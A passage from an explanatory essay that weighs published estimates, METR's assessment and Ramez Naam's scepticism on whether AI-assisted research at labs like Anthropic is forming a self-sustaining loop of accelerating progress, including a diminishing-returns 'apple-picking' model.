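One published estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion that the loop falls short. Other uncertainties could strengthen that conclusion. Better algorithms may deliver their full gains only with more training compute, which would make 6.5 too high. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months. Two of the authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

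Over the same 16 points, a self-sustaining loop would require a productivity gain of about 12 times. Anthropic's staff reported roughly that gain in informal polls in October, but they were using a newer, more capable model, for which the threshold would be higher. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

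Even a precise measurement of speed would not show whether AI progress is amplifying itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a k of 0.1 to 0.2. Noahpinion's summary of the debate, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that Naam takes OpenAI's task data as evidence that AI can still automate only short stretches of research. The frequent interventions in four-to-eight-hour tasks support his view, but they don't show how much time the agents saved, since a researcher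 who corrects an agent once may still finish much sooner.

Naam also saw no sign that AI progress had sped up. METR's later finding weakens this argument because it covers Anthropic's unreleased models, which Naam could not have seen. The finding also fits poorly with his estimate of the loop's strength, a k of 0.1 to 0.2. That would eventually raise the pace of progress by only 11% to 25%, whereas METR's best guesses imply that AI has already raised Anthropic's pace by about 70%.

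His point about diminishing returns is harder to dismiss. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the higher ones to people. Such a robot could greatly speed up the harvest at first and then contribute little until someone built a taller one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks AI research contains a huge amount of low-hanging fruit, much as mathematics did, and that persistent agents will soon pick it. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.
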